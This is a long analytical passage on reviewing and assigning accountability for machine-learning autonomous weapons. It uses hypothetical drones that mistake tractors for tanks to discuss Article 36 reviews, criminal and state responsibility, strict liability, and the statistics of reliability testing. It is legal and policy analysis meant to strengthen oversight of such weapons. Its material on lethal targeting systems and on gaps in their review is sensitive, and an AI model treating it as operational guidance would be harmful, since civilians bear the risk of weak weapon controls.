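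The usual alternative is to check the weapon repeatedly while it is in service. McFarland and Assaad treat a 2021 article by Vestner and Rossi as representative of this view. Under Vestner and Rossi's proposal, a state would certify the system for a limited set of scenarios and openly admit that the tests were incomplete. The developers would then monitor it in operation and report to regulators, who could reassess it and order corrections. Vestner and Rossi call this "runtime verification". It measures the weapon under real conditions and gives commanders some means of keeping control over it.

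Vestner and Rossi go further and expect continuous checking to stop the system's unpredictability from leading to breaches of the law. That is too optimistic, because a monitor that discovers a new fault when the drone bombs a tractor has discovered it too late to prevent the strike. Prevention would require something to compare the drone's intended action with a limit beforehand and block it if it exceeded that limit. Late discovery is also a legal problem. The American military lawyer W. Hays Parks, whom McFarland and Assaad quote, read Article 36 as forward-looking. If reviewers examine only what a weapon has already learned, it may have been fighting for days in a form that nobody approved, which the article was meant to prevent.

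McFarland and Assaad therefore propose that each repeated review must cover both how the weapon behaves now and what it might reasonably learn to do before the next review. The state may let the weapon keep learning until then if the reviewers are sufficiently certain that all of this behaviour is lawful. A series of such reviews would satisfy Article 36 because each would assess the weapon's possible future behaviour as well as its present behaviour.

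In the toy recogniser, the tractor becomes a target when the weight for trees passes about 1.64. Suppose engineers can guarantee that a Drone C raises this weight from its starting value of 0.2 by no more than 0.1 a day, and that nothing else changes. The tractor is safe from this error for fourteen days, so a second review after ten days would meet the condition. But by the tenth day the weight may have reached 1.2, which leaves only four days. The reviewers would have to return sooner, restore the old weights or switch the learning off. The right interval depends on how fast the weapon can learn and how close it already is to a mistake, so a review on a fixed schedule could come much too late.

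Whether engineers can guarantee anything similar for real recognisers, which have millions of interacting weights, is a hard technical question. The condition depends entirely on the answer. If nobody can say what Drone C might learn by tomorrow, a daily or even hourly review is not enough. McFarland and Assaad are closer to the Red Cross here than one might expect, because they defend repeated reviews only for weapons whose learning somebody has limited. A Drone C with no limits on its learning would fail their test.

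Drone B meets the condition much more easily. It learns nothing between releases, so R adds nothing to B and each version only needs to be lawful as it stands. The remaining question is whether lawyers must look at all fifty-two versions in a year.

### Optimising and learning something new

McFarland and Assaad would exempt some changes from a new review by distinguishing optimisation from new behaviour. They describe a weapon that locates and shoots targets, and learns that it hits moving targets more often if it aims slightly ahead of them. The weapon has become better at the same task.

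Requiring a new review only when a weapon's task changes would be far too permissive. Drone C's task is to find and bomb armoured vehicles. After it learns that armour often stands under trees, its task is unchanged and it finds more tanks, but it also starts to bomb tractors. McFarland and Assaad avoid this problem by counting an improvement as optimisation only if it does not raise the risk of unlawful behaviour. Their shooting weapon, for example, must not learn to fire at targets closer to civilians than the original review assumed, even if doing so would destroy more targets. Learning that increases the risk to civilians, or creates a different kind of risk, needs a new review.

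With that addition, the line gives the right answer about the trees. But the line now depends almost entirely on the addition, so somebody has to measure the risk before anyone can say which side a change falls on. Engineers can do this for Drone B. Before each weekly release, they can run the new version on a stored set of tractors, buses and ambulances and compare its mistakes with those of the last approved version. If the mistakes have not increased, they could release it under the existing approval. Some results would be hard to judge. A rise from 10 mistaken tractors in 1,000 to 12 could be chance, and a version might do better on tractors and worse on ambulances. But the engineers would at least recognize these cases and could send them to a lawyer.

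A deliberate addition to the task is easier to classify. If the army retrains Drone B to attack supply trucks as well as armour, that is new behaviour whatever the error rate, because trucks raise different questions about who may be driving them. The AUKUS teams did something similar when they altered models in flight to add new targets, though in a surveillance trial.

Nobody measures Drone C's mistakes before it uses what it has learned, so the line cannot serve as a release test for Drone C. It can only be a design requirement, so engineers must build the learning so that it cannot cross the line. The weapons lawyer William Boothby, whom McFarland and Assaad also quote, takes a similar view. He would accept learning that makes a weapon better at recognising civilians and reject learning that lets it loosen limits set to reflect targeting law. For everything in between, he wants tests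 of how the learning is limited and whether all its possible outcomes comply.

Boothby's extremes are clear, but one update can belong to both. Footage from a village might teach Drone C to recognise people on foot more reliably, while the same change in weights makes it score the villagers' tractors higher. A weapon can also become less restrained without any change to its written limits. In the tree example, the threshold stayed at 0.8, and an engineer who inspected the firing rules would have found them all intact. Boothby's prohibition would therefore have to cover what the weapon does as well as its written limits.

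### Reviews in hours

Even for Drone B, the speed of war may defeat a careful review. At a symposium in May 2025, military lawyers and engineers worked through a case in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and an autonomous weapon stops recognising them. The remedy is a software update, and in war the army might want it within hours. McKee and Colclough (2025), in *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, use the case to argue that the US Army's present arrangement, in which a central office reviews weapons and substantial modifications, is a "single point of failure" that cannot keep up with changes at the front. They offer three remedies:

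- Legal advisers in front-line units could carry out a preliminary review, with final approval moving up the legal chain as the weapon matures.
- Headquarters could review a base system once and let lawyers in the theatre of war review modifications to it.
- A central board could rank requests by urgency and use software to screen them.

The second proposal suits Drone B best, particularly if the central review also says which changes the theatre may approve and which tests must come first. The tests matter because a recogniser retrained on pictures of tanks covered in tyres may learn to treat tyres as evidence of a tank, and could then mistake a pile of tyres on a farm for one. A lawyer with two hours to approve the update would need to know that this mistake is likely and have the pictures to test for it. McKee and Colclough leave open when retraining a previously approved system on new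 enemy tactics requires another legal review, and the workload depends on the answer.

Vestner and Borgesano see cyber operations as a model, because a military lawyer who advises on a particular operation may also be able to conduct the review. Germany reviews cyber tools alongside the planning of the operation. The comparison is imperfect because programmers usually tailor a cyber tool to one target or operation, so the lawyer can assess the tool and its intended use together. By contrast, a lawyer who approves Drone B for a week over farmland doesn't know which vehicles it will meet.

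Buchan accepts that a battlefield commander may carry out an Article 36 review, normally with a legal adviser. But he doubts that they will have the technical knowledge to review AI systems, or access to engineers who have it. They may also lack the legal knowledge, because a review must cover human rights and environmental law as well as the law of war. He suggests that a varied team of experts away from the front may sometimes be the only group able to carry out the review properly. This is a serious objection to a full review near the front, but a weaker objection to a narrow check of one modification, with the legal standard and the test pictures supplied in advance.

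Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, propose saving time earlier in the process by placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, so that review runs alongside development. The advisers would help when the company asked and would add no oversight. Wood and Hamilton observe that testing a machine-learning system can take longer than building its next version, and that cutting paperwork does not change this. A fault found at the end can also force the firm to rework every version built on the faulty one.

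Legal advice within the firm could well prevent bad designs. An adviser who knew about harvest season might ask for pictures of tractors before training began. But this advice would not test the finished version, and a firm in a hurry could choose not to ask for it. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, warn that states may come to rely too heavily on suppliers to deliver systems that comply with the law. According to the ICRC guide, whose position Buchan repeats, a state buying a weapon must conduct its own review and cannot simply rely on the manufacturer's opinion. Advice within the firm can speed up that review, but the state still has to reach its own conclusion.

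### Five hundred drones and a handful of experts

McFarland and Assaad raise three practical difficulties with reviewing learning weapons in the field: reaching the weapons during combat, finding experts, and covering a large force in which each unit may have learned something different.

Reviewers can manage access to the drones in the farm example, because they return to base and a technician can copy their weights between flights. If a drone that explodes on its target learns during its only flight, it can't be reviewed again, so the review before launch has to cover everything it could learn on the way. That might be possible for a twenty-minute flight with tight limits on learning, but it is much harder to imagine for a weapon that waits over an area for a day. Bad weather or jamming could also keep a returning drone away past its next review date, and then the safe course would be for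 it to stop learning until somebody can examine it.

Experts are harder to provide because reviewers need to understand training methods and test results as well as law, and few states are known to review weapons at all. *Keeping up with conflict*, published in The Strategist in 2019, reported from discussions between the ICRC and governments that military lawyers should receive technical training in the systems they examine. It also noted that gathering evidence for a review becomes more expensive as weapons become more sophisticated. Reviewing Drone B every week would make an occasional expense continuous and require a permanent staff.

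Drone C would take the longest to review. If one team needs half a day for each of 500 drones, a single round takes 250 working days. Five teams would need 50 working days, and by then the first drones reviewed would have been learning for another ten weeks. Checking a sample is faster but unreliable when the drones differ. If five of the 500 have drifted badly, a random sample of 20 will miss all five about four times out of five.

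One proposed remedy is for each weapon to report on its own learning, so that its users know when it may need a new review. McFarland and Assaad note that researchers are working on automated testing of this kind, but regard it as only part of a solution. A report of how much the weights have changed would give users little idea whether a drone now mistakes tractors for tanks. It would be more useful for the drone to run its changed recogniser on a stored set of labelled pictures and report how many tractors it mistakes for tanks. This test would not detect errors on kinds of vehicle missing from the set, because the drone would have no correct labels to check its answers against.

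The army could instead use federated learning and test the merged recogniser before any drone receives it. Reviewers would then examine one version instead of 500, but the army would be flying Drone B and would give up whatever advantage it hoped to gain from a drone that adapts during flight.

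## The view that accountability does not depend on predicting the weapon

Some lawyers and philosophers accept that nobody may be able to predict what Drone C will do, and that legal reviews may fail to keep up with it. They still think someone can be held accountable for any harm it causes, because several branches of law assign responsibility for events that nobody foresaw. Crootof (2016) adds in *War Torts* that a weapon's lawfulness has never depended on whether an individual can be held accountable for violations that result from its use.

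These branches of law differ a great deal in what they require somebody to have known. To compare them, suppose a drone bombs the tractor and kills its driver, and the driver's family wants somebody held accountable.

### The state

A state is responsible under international law if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Attribution is fairly easy here because a state answers for what its armed forces do, even when they disobey orders. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) argues that the state always remains responsible because a commander has to authorise the deployment. It proposes treating machine-learning weapons that can change their own rules "beyond a predetermined framework" as agents of the state, much like the army. This may be unnecessary as long as soldiers launch the drones, but it would make it hard for a state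 to excuse itself by arguing that a Drone C had learned something nobody authorised.

Breach is harder to prove. If a treaty bans a weapon outright, a state breaches it by using the weapon, whatever anyone knew. But lawyers disagree about whether an army breaches the duty to distinguish civilians when it honestly and reasonably mistakes a tractor for a tank. If such a mistake is not a breach, the family's case rests on the duty to take precautions. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is not civilian, and to take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons. States generally take "feasible" to mean what was practically possible in the circumstances at the time, so the case again depends on what the army knew or could have found out.

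That is still much less than predicting the strike. Suppose the army already held 300 labelled pictures of tractors under trees from the previous month's missions, and nobody ran the current recogniser on them. The dates on the picture files and the list of tests would prove that nobody had. An investigator could then run Drone A's or Drone B's stored version of the recogniser on those pictures. If it mistook 40 of them for tanks, the investigator would know roughly what result the missing test would have given.

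For Drone C, there may be no stored version to run, so the family could instead challenge the choice of weapon. They would need to show that the army knew the drone changed itself, that it had a tested Drone A available, and that it would have lost little by using Drone A or switching the learning off. The main evidence would be procurement papers, the record of the learning setting and a comparison of how many tanks each drone finds. Drone C's unpredictability would count against the state here. The army's best reply would be that Drone A kept missing tanks under trees, which could make the choice of Drone C reasonable.

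A state that loses owes reparation, which can be restoration of what was lost, compensation, or "satisfaction", such as an apology or an acknowledgement of the breach. However, a victim's family usually depends on its own government to bring the claim, and the International Court of Justice can hear it only if both states have consented. When Crootof wrote, 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction, and four of the five permanent members of the Security Council had not. Iran sued the United States over Flight 655, the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down. The United States contested jurisdiction and settled in 1996, agreeing to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting fault.

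### Commanders, engineers and the mental element

Criminal law requires proof about a person's mind. Article 30 of the International Criminal Court's statute sets intent and knowledge as the default mental element. The accused must have meant to do what they did, and must have either meant to cause the result or been aware that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have read that phrase as requiring near certainty. Under this rule, a commander's knowledge that the drone might bomb a tractor is not enough to convict them.

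Additional Protocol I treats certain attacks on civilians as grave breaches if someone commits them "wilfully". Crootof follows the usual reading of that word, which covers recklessness as well as intent. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it without justification. A court that applies this reading could convict a reckless commander whom the International Criminal Court would have to acquit, though ordinary carelessness is not enough under either rule.

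Suppose a commander has signed for a test report showing that Drone A mistakes 5 tractors in 100 for tanks. If one drone flies over one tractor, the commander knows of a 5 per cent risk. That is well short of what Article 30 requires, but sending the drone might still be reckless, depending on what the mission could achieve. If all 500 drones fly and each passes a different tractor, they will bomb 25 tractors on average. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that they bomb none is 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or less than one in a hundred billion.

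The commander knows that some tractor will be hit, but not which one. A prosecutor could argue that this knowledge satisfies Article 30. The defence would answer that the commander was aiming at tanks, and that anyone who orders a large bombing campaign knows some bombs will hit the wrong thing. The defence would probably win on a charge of "intentionally directing" attacks against civilians. But a measured error rate can still establish that the commander knew of a risk, even if nobody can predict a single decision. For Drone C, the signed report would describe an old version, so a charge of recklessness would need other documents, such as the maker's warning about drift and a message telling the commander that nobody had tested the drones since they began to learn.

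Article 28 of the statute sets a lower threshold for command responsibility. A military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under his or her effective control if the commander knew or "should have known" about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. A civilian superior is responsible only if he or she knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

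Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, agrees with Human Rights Watch that a machine cannot be the criminal subordinate. But in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he points out that people program and operate the machine. Suppose a technician knows that this week's Drone B bombs tractors and loads it to kill farmers. The technician has committed a crime, and a colonel who should have known and did nothing may also be responsible. The prosecutor may not need the technician's name, because the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Orić case that it was enough to show that the perpetrators belonged to a group under the superior's control. A release log that shows which unit loaded the version, together with error reports sent to the colonel's office, could provide much of the proof.

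### Heller and Bo on honest mistakes

If nobody in the chain had a guilty mind, there is no crime and therefore no command responsibility. Heller accepts that autonomous weapons will produce such cases but argues that soldiers do too, because an honest mistake about a target is not a war crime even if it was grossly negligent. Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan. On this argument, the responsibility gap would be a reason to ban autonomous weapons only if they made more of these unpunishable mistakes than soldiers do.

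Heller also thinks responsibility can be easier to establish when many people are involved. If a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen, the officer who activated it may not have known about the problem, but a programmer who tested the recogniser may have. The programmer could then be guilty of aiding and abetting. In the farm vehicle case, the relevant record might be an engineer's test sheet on tractors, which the commander never received. Once a drone is known to behave unpredictably, an officer who keeps using it can hardly claim not to have known the risk.

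This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a single unpunishable death is enough to condemn a weapon, but it is less reassuring about the total number of such deaths. If a drone makes half as many mistakes per attack as a pilot, but is so cheap that the army carries out ten times as many attacks, it will still cause five times as many unpunishable deaths.

Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, objects to accepting the existing gap as normal. Bo (2025) argues in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that comparing human and machine error is misleading because most armed forces plan to use humans and machines together. There are also few statistics on human targeting mistakes to compare with machine error. Calling an error a "mistake" can hide a series of failures. An analyst might label a loader arm as a gun barrel, an engineer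 might skip the tractor test to meet a deadline, and an officer might approve the target after a few seconds. Each could honestly believe that someone else was responsible.

Bo expects criminal law to shift in response. Prosecutors would look more at omissions, such as failing to supervise a weapon, and less at the act of firing it. The mental element would move from intent towards knowledge and risk, so courts would examine whether the accused could foresee and understand the danger to civilians. Bo raises the possibility of charging programmers and even the people who did the legal review. But when Bo wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system. Bo cites accidents with automated aircraft and self-driving cars as examples of the misplaced blame that Elish warned about.

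Bo's approach fits the farm vehicle case better than a search for one person with a guilty mind. The evidence would include the labelling history, the cancelled test and the record of how long the officer looked at the picture. However, the approach makes foreseeability more important, and Bo concedes that courts may be unable to establish causation for some opaque systems. The approach is also partly a forecast of how courts will behave, and Article 30 would limit how far the International Criminal Court could follow it.

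Heller replies in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) that telling a pickup truck from a tank is a matter of recognising objects, which people do rather badly. Heller would permit an autonomous weapon only in situations where it can comply with the law at least as well as soldiers, and would require the state that wants to use it to show this. This is close to the trained-operator standard that some commentators propose for legal reviews. A test before launch cannot show that Drone C will still meet Heller's standard after an hour of learning, so the standard seems to exclude Drone C unless engineers can limit what it learns, even though Heller is one of the best-known opponents of the accountability objection.

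### Payment without fault

Crootof considers criminal law unsuited to accidents. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation. Crootof defines a "war tort" as a serious violation of international humanitarian law that makes the state responsible. For autonomous weapons, Crootof would make this liability strict, so the state would pay even if everyone took reasonable care.

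One reason for strict liability is that victims could almost never prove who had been careless with such complicated software. Crootof also compares these weapons to other lawful but very dangerous activities. In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case of 1868, a mill owner had to pay when his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been negligent himself. Strict liability also gives an army a reason to fly less, or to fly where there are no farms, as well as to test carefully. Under a negligence rule, an army that tests Drone A properly pays nothing for the 25 tractors, and still nothing if it flies twice as many missions and destroys 50. Under strict liability, it pays for every tractor, so flying twice as many missions doubles what it owes.

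The family's task would be much simpler. They would need wreckage or a launch record to show whose drone it was, and proof of the death and their losses. Crootof suggests a special tribunal and independent representatives who could sue for victims, because families often lack the means to sue and governments may have political reasons not to.

But strict liability does not solve the problem of honest mistakes. The 2016 proposal still requires a serious violation of the law of war, so if a reasonable mistake is not a violation, the state is not liable for it. In a later article with the same main title, *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) observes that nobody is liable for harm that is lawful but unintended, and proposes that states should pay for this harm as well. Only this wider proposal would clearly cover the driver's family.

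States might not agree to this, but Crootof thinks they may resist blame more than they resist paying. The United States offered money to the families of Flight 655's passengers soon after the attack while rejecting accusations of a crime. It also paid about $32 million to civilians harmed in Afghanistan and Iraq, or to their families, between 2001 and the spring of 2007. These payments are evidence of some willingness to pay, but they were voluntary and small enough that they probably had little effect on how a large army fights. A binding duty to pay for every mistake would be a much bigger commitment.

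### The manufacturer

The family could also sue the company that built the drone. Rethinking SLIC, a project on liability for international crimes, notes that civil claims do not require the mental element of a crime. The family would typically have to show that the company was negligent or sold a defective product. For Drone A, they might find that the company's training data included hardly any tractors. For Drone B, the question would be who trained the version that flew, since the army's own analysts may have done it. For Drone C, the family might challenge the design of the learning procedure, for instance because it treated the drone's own confident scores as correct labels.

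War makes these claims much harder. The philosopher Peter Asaro told the Future of Life Institute that the American military could sue a supplier for a bad product, but that "you don't really have liability in war". American law also gives contractors a special defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea, and the co-pilot drowned because, his father claimed, the escape hatch was badly designed. The court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if

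- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

If the army approved a specification for Drone A that did not mention tractors, and the drone meets it, the third condition may decide the case. The family's lawyers would look for the company's test results on tractors and for a letter sending them to the army. If the tests had shown the danger but the company had not told the army, and the army did not already know, the defence should fail. But if the company had never tested the drone on tractors, it might not have known of any danger to report.

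It is unclear how the defence would apply to Drone C. A claimant could argue that no official approved the recogniser in use when the drone fired, because it did not exist when the government gave its approval. The company would reply that the government approved the learning procedure, and that the drone learned exactly as specified. Even a claimant who won this argument could lose if the harm arose from combat. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected claims over Flight 655 for that reason, both against the government and against the makers of the ship's air-defence system.

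### A tolerable rate of failure

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) reply to Sparrow by comparing weapons with other engineered products. No engineer can promise that a product will never fail, so regulators decide how much failure to tolerate. Simpson and Müller would apply the same approach to autonomous weapons, and responsibility would depend on whether the weapon meets the tolerated failure rate.

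Suppose a regulator allows a drone to mistake 2 farm vehicles in 100 for tanks, in daylight over farmland. The maker is responsible if the drone does worse under those conditions, and an officer who sends it out at night without approval is responsible for that decision. If the drone meets the standard and the officer respects the conditions, perhaps nobody is to blame when it mistakes a particular tractor for a tank, but the regulator still has to defend the choice of 2 in 100. Müller defends this remaining gap in responsibility in a separate chapter that Heller quotes, calling a principle that allows no gaps "untenable in practice".

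This approach would give legal weight to the error rates that Matthias dismissed. Because even a drone that meets the standard will sometimes bomb a tractor, investigators would need more than the record of one strike. They would also need to know how many tractors the drones flew over and left alone. If the drones encountered 200 tractors in all, the standard would allow about 4 mistakes on average. If analysts found 12 in the footage, the maker would need to explain why, since drones that met the standard would do that badly by chance less than once in a thousand times.

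For Drone C, the regulator would also have to decide whether to judge the fleet's average failure rate or each drone's own. Suppose 495 of the 500 drones mistake 1 per cent of tractors for tanks, and the other 5 have drifted so badly that they mistake 60 per cent. If all of them see equally many tractors, the average is about 1.6 per cent, and the fleet passes. But a farmer driving a tractor under one of the five bad drones would still face a 60 per cent chance of being mistaken for a tank. The standard would have to apply to each drone's recogniser in its current state, and somebody would have to measure that recogniser's failure rate.

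The regulator would also have to be independent enough to set a strict figure. Simpson and Müller treat the fair distribution of risk as the central moral issue. The driver's family could reasonably ask why the driver had to accept a 2 per cent risk from a foreign army's drone when their own government probably had no say in the figure.

### Blame, and the advantage of not knowing

Human Rights Watch objects that a no-fault fund condemns nobody, and the same objection applies to strict liability. Crootof can reply that the state publicly accepts fault, that it may owe an apology, and that prosecutors can still charge anyone who acted recklessly or intentionally. That reply seems adequate for a real accident but weaker where an engineer skipped the tractor test, because the treasury pays, the engineer may lose nothing, and an army with a large budget can treat the payments as a routine expense.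 Disciplinary rules and dismissals could partly address this, but only if the payment leads to an inquiry into who skipped the test.

The more serious objection is that ignorance may become a defence. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out that intent, knowledge and recklessness are especially hard to prove when learning makes a machine's behaviour unpredictable. Scherer (2016) similarly argues that the less human supervision a weapon has, the harder it is to prove, for command responsibility, that the commander "should have known".

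Suppose two armies have the same drone. One tests it on tractors, finds 5 mistakes in 100, records the result and uses the drone anyway. The other never tests it. Under Article 30, neither commander is likely to have the required knowledge of a particular death, but only the first has signed a document that a prosecutor can use to argue recklessness. Criminal law on its own could therefore reward an army for not testing.

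The other routes mostly avoid this problem. An army that skipped a test it could easily have run has probably not taken every feasible precaution. Under strict liability, both armies owe the same for the same deaths. Where the rule is a tolerable failure rate and the regulator demands proof in advance, an army that never tested its drone should not be flying it. Even in criminal law, the advantage of not testing is limited. A commander who knows that Drone C changes itself and that nobody has checked it since is already aware of a risk. Ignorance works best as a defence for a commander whom nobody told, and in that case investigators should turn to the people who kept quiet.

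Missing records do not necessarily help the state either. In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, about mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice allowed a state to rely more freely on inference when the other side had exclusive control of the place where the evidence lay. A court might extend this reasoning to an army that failed to save Drone C's weights when only it could have done so. The extension would be modest, but no court appears to have made it for a weapon's software.

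Another remedy is to make commanders state beforehand what they know. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) adapts the advance care directive, in which patients decide on treatment they may later be unable to discuss. Before a mission, commanders would work with the autonomous system in trials and simulations, slowed down or sped up so that people could follow its decisions. They would then sign an "advance control directive" that authorises certain actions and accepts responsibility for them. For the farm vehicle, the directive could list the tractor tests, the error rate and the area where the drone may fly. If the entry for tractors were left blank, commanders would find it hard to claim later that they had not thought of them.

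A directive for Drone A would remain accurate as long as the operating conditions stayed the same. For Drone B, the commander would need to sign again, or at least see new test results, with each version. For Drone C, the directive could describe only the recogniser at launch and any limits the engineers had placed on its learning, so it should specify how far the drone may change before the authorisation lapses. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough for such a directive to satisfy the law. A commander who signs without that assurance has at least recorded that he or she accepted the risk.

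## Whether testing can cover a learning weapon's whole operating life

The commander who signs for a drone, the lawyer who approves a new version and the regulator who tolerates 2 mistakes in 100 all rely on a measured error rate. The amount of testing needed to establish that rate depends on how low it has to be and how long the recogniser stays the same afterwards.

Suppose the army sets a stricter standard than the regulator and wants to show that a drone will attack fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the farm vehicles it flies over. Each trial is one pass over one farm vehicle, and the drone fails if it attacks.

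### How many clean trials are enough

Let r be the chance of a wrongful attack in a single trial. The chance of getting through one trial without a mistake is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − r)ⁿ. A drone with r = 0.001 would complete 1,000 trials without a mistake about 37 per cent of the time, so 1,000 clean trials show very little. Testers usually want enough trials that a drone this bad would pass only 5 per cent of the time, which is what "95 per cent confidence" means here. Setting (1 − r)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate still compatible with n clean trials:

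r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the exact formula gives 2,995 trials. The regulator's 2 in 100 would take only 149.

These numbers assume the drone makes no mistakes. If it makes one, the army needs about 4,740 trials to support the same claim, and if it makes two, about 6,300. Even a drone twice as safe as required, which attacks 1 farm vehicle in 2,000, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a mistake. To pass nine times out of ten, a drone would need a true error rate of about 1 in 28,000.

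The calculation also assumes that

- the farm vehicles in the trials are like a random sample of those the drone will meet in use;
- the trials are independent, so one result doesn't help to predict the next;
- the failure rate stays the same during the test and afterwards;
- the testers notice every failure.

Tests can easily fail to be independent. If the army takes 2,995 pictures of only 300 tractors, and the drone treats every picture of a given tractor alike, the army has in effect run 300 trials, and the bound is about 1 in 100. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives assessors a way to include their doubts about independence in the calculation and see whether those doubts make much difference.

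### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, made this argument about software in 1993. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers software that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years on average for the first failure.

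They also examined whether testers could save time by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to under 0.0008 after the sixth. On that trend, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the clean-trial formula to self-driving cars. At the time, crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent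 would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving. By the same rule, measuring a drone's rate of 1 in 1,000 to within 20 per cent would require about 96,000 trials.

Both results show that testing cannot work by itself when failures must be extremely rare, though they are sometimes cited as showing that it cannot work at all. Kalra and Paddock thought a few million miles could be enough to establish acceptable rates of injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths. An army could run 2,995 trials of Drone A, and the drone would not change after testing.

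But 1 in 1,000 may not be strict enough. If each of 500 drones flies over one farm vehicle a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means a wrongful attack every two days. Keeping the whole fleet to one a year would require a rate of about 1 in 182,500, and showing that would take nearly 547,000 trials without a wrongful attack. So when an army uses a weapon on a large scale, even a frozen one would have to be tested for failures too rare to measure easily.

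### Fifty-two versions and five hundred drones

Learning breaks the assumption that the failure rate stays the same. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) explains that, under the usual statistical methods, any change in a system or its use invalidates the earlier evidence. The newsletter article *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* warns that each software update or new operating area can weaken predictions based on past driving.

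If every weekly version of Drone B needs its own 2,995 trials, a year of testing takes 52 × 2,995 = 155,740 trials. If all 500 Drone Cs develop different recognisers every week, the total is 500 times larger, or about 77.9 million. Both figures assume that the army can't infer anything about one version from another's results, and that every recogniser must meet the standard on its own. The second figure also treats Drone C as if it changed only once a week. Butler and Finelli say in a footnote that a system whose failure rate varies over time needs even more testing, because testers have to sample it at each point in its life that matters.

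How long this testing takes depends on what a trial involves. If each trial is a real flight on a range that can stage 100 a day, a single version of Drone B takes 30 days to test, and the army will have released four more by then. Drone C would need more than 2,000 years of testing for each year of service. But if a trial means showing the recogniser a stored picture, one computer that scores 100 pictures a second could run all 77.9 million trials in about nine days. The army could use the same 2,995 pictures to test every recogniser.

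Engineers therefore cannot fly new tests for every version, but they can still test each one on stored pictures. Whether that is good enough depends on how well the scores predict what the drone will do in the air. Reusing the pictures can also make the scores less reliable, because engineers who retrain Drone B until it passes are partly fitting it to the test. Someone other than the people who train the drone should therefore keep the final test pictures.

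The army could cut the number of flights by setting a standard for the fleet's average. For each test, it would pick a random drone at a random moment in the year, copy its recogniser and fly the copy over one farm vehicle. If no copy attacked in 2,995 such flights, the army could conclude with the usual confidence that the average rate of attack on farm vehicles, across all drones and weeks, was below 1 in 1,000. But it would know this only at the end of the year, and a few drones could still have a much higher rate than the average.

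### When old evidence still counts

Discarding all the evidence about last week's version seems too harsh if this week's version makes the same decision about almost every vehicle. The simplest way to keep some of that evidence is a regression test, in which engineers run the new version on cases the old version handled correctly. This catches known mistakes if they return, but it provides little evidence about vehicles not included in those cases.

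Comparing the old and new versions on recent footage covers more. Each wrongful attack by the new version is either one the old version would also have made or one the update introduced, so the new version's rate cannot exceed the old version's rate plus the rate of introduced mistakes. Suppose recent footage contains 50,000 vehicles that the old version left alone, and the new version would attack 120 of them. Analysts need to examine only those 120. If all of them are tanks that the old version missed, the formula gives an upper limit of about 6 introduced mistakes per 100,000 such vehicles. The army would still need good evidence about the old version, and the footage would have to resemble the next week's missions.

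This could work well for Drone B, but not for Drone C, which immediately uses what it learns. Engineers should also test the whole weapon, not just the recogniser. A new version of the recogniser that makes fewer mistakes could still lead to more wrongful attacks if a separate safety check caught the old version's mistakes but misses the new one's.

#### Starting from a cautious belief

Bayesian statistics lets assessors state what they already believe as a probability, called a prior, and update it as trial results come in. An engineer who has repaired a known fault has some reason to expect the new version to be safer, but classical formulas don't take that into account.

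The danger is that the prior does most of the work. Researchers at City, University of London, have developed a cautious form in which assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend. The method then searches all the priors that fit those beliefs and reports the lowest confidence that any of them would give. In the 2022 paper by Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, the assessor holds with confidence φ that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one was. If the old version has an almost unlimited record without failures, the lowest confidence in the new version after n clean trials is

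φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − r)ⁿ].

Here r is the highest failure rate allowed, ε is a stricter rate, and φ is the probability the assessor gave, before testing, that a version would meet ε. If φ = 0.9, ε = 1 in 10,000 and r = 1 in 1,000, the assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the new version meets ε. Each trial without a failure multiplies those odds by about 1.0009, because a good version is slightly more likely to pass than a bad one. Reaching 95 per cent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, which takes about 830 trials instead of 2,995.

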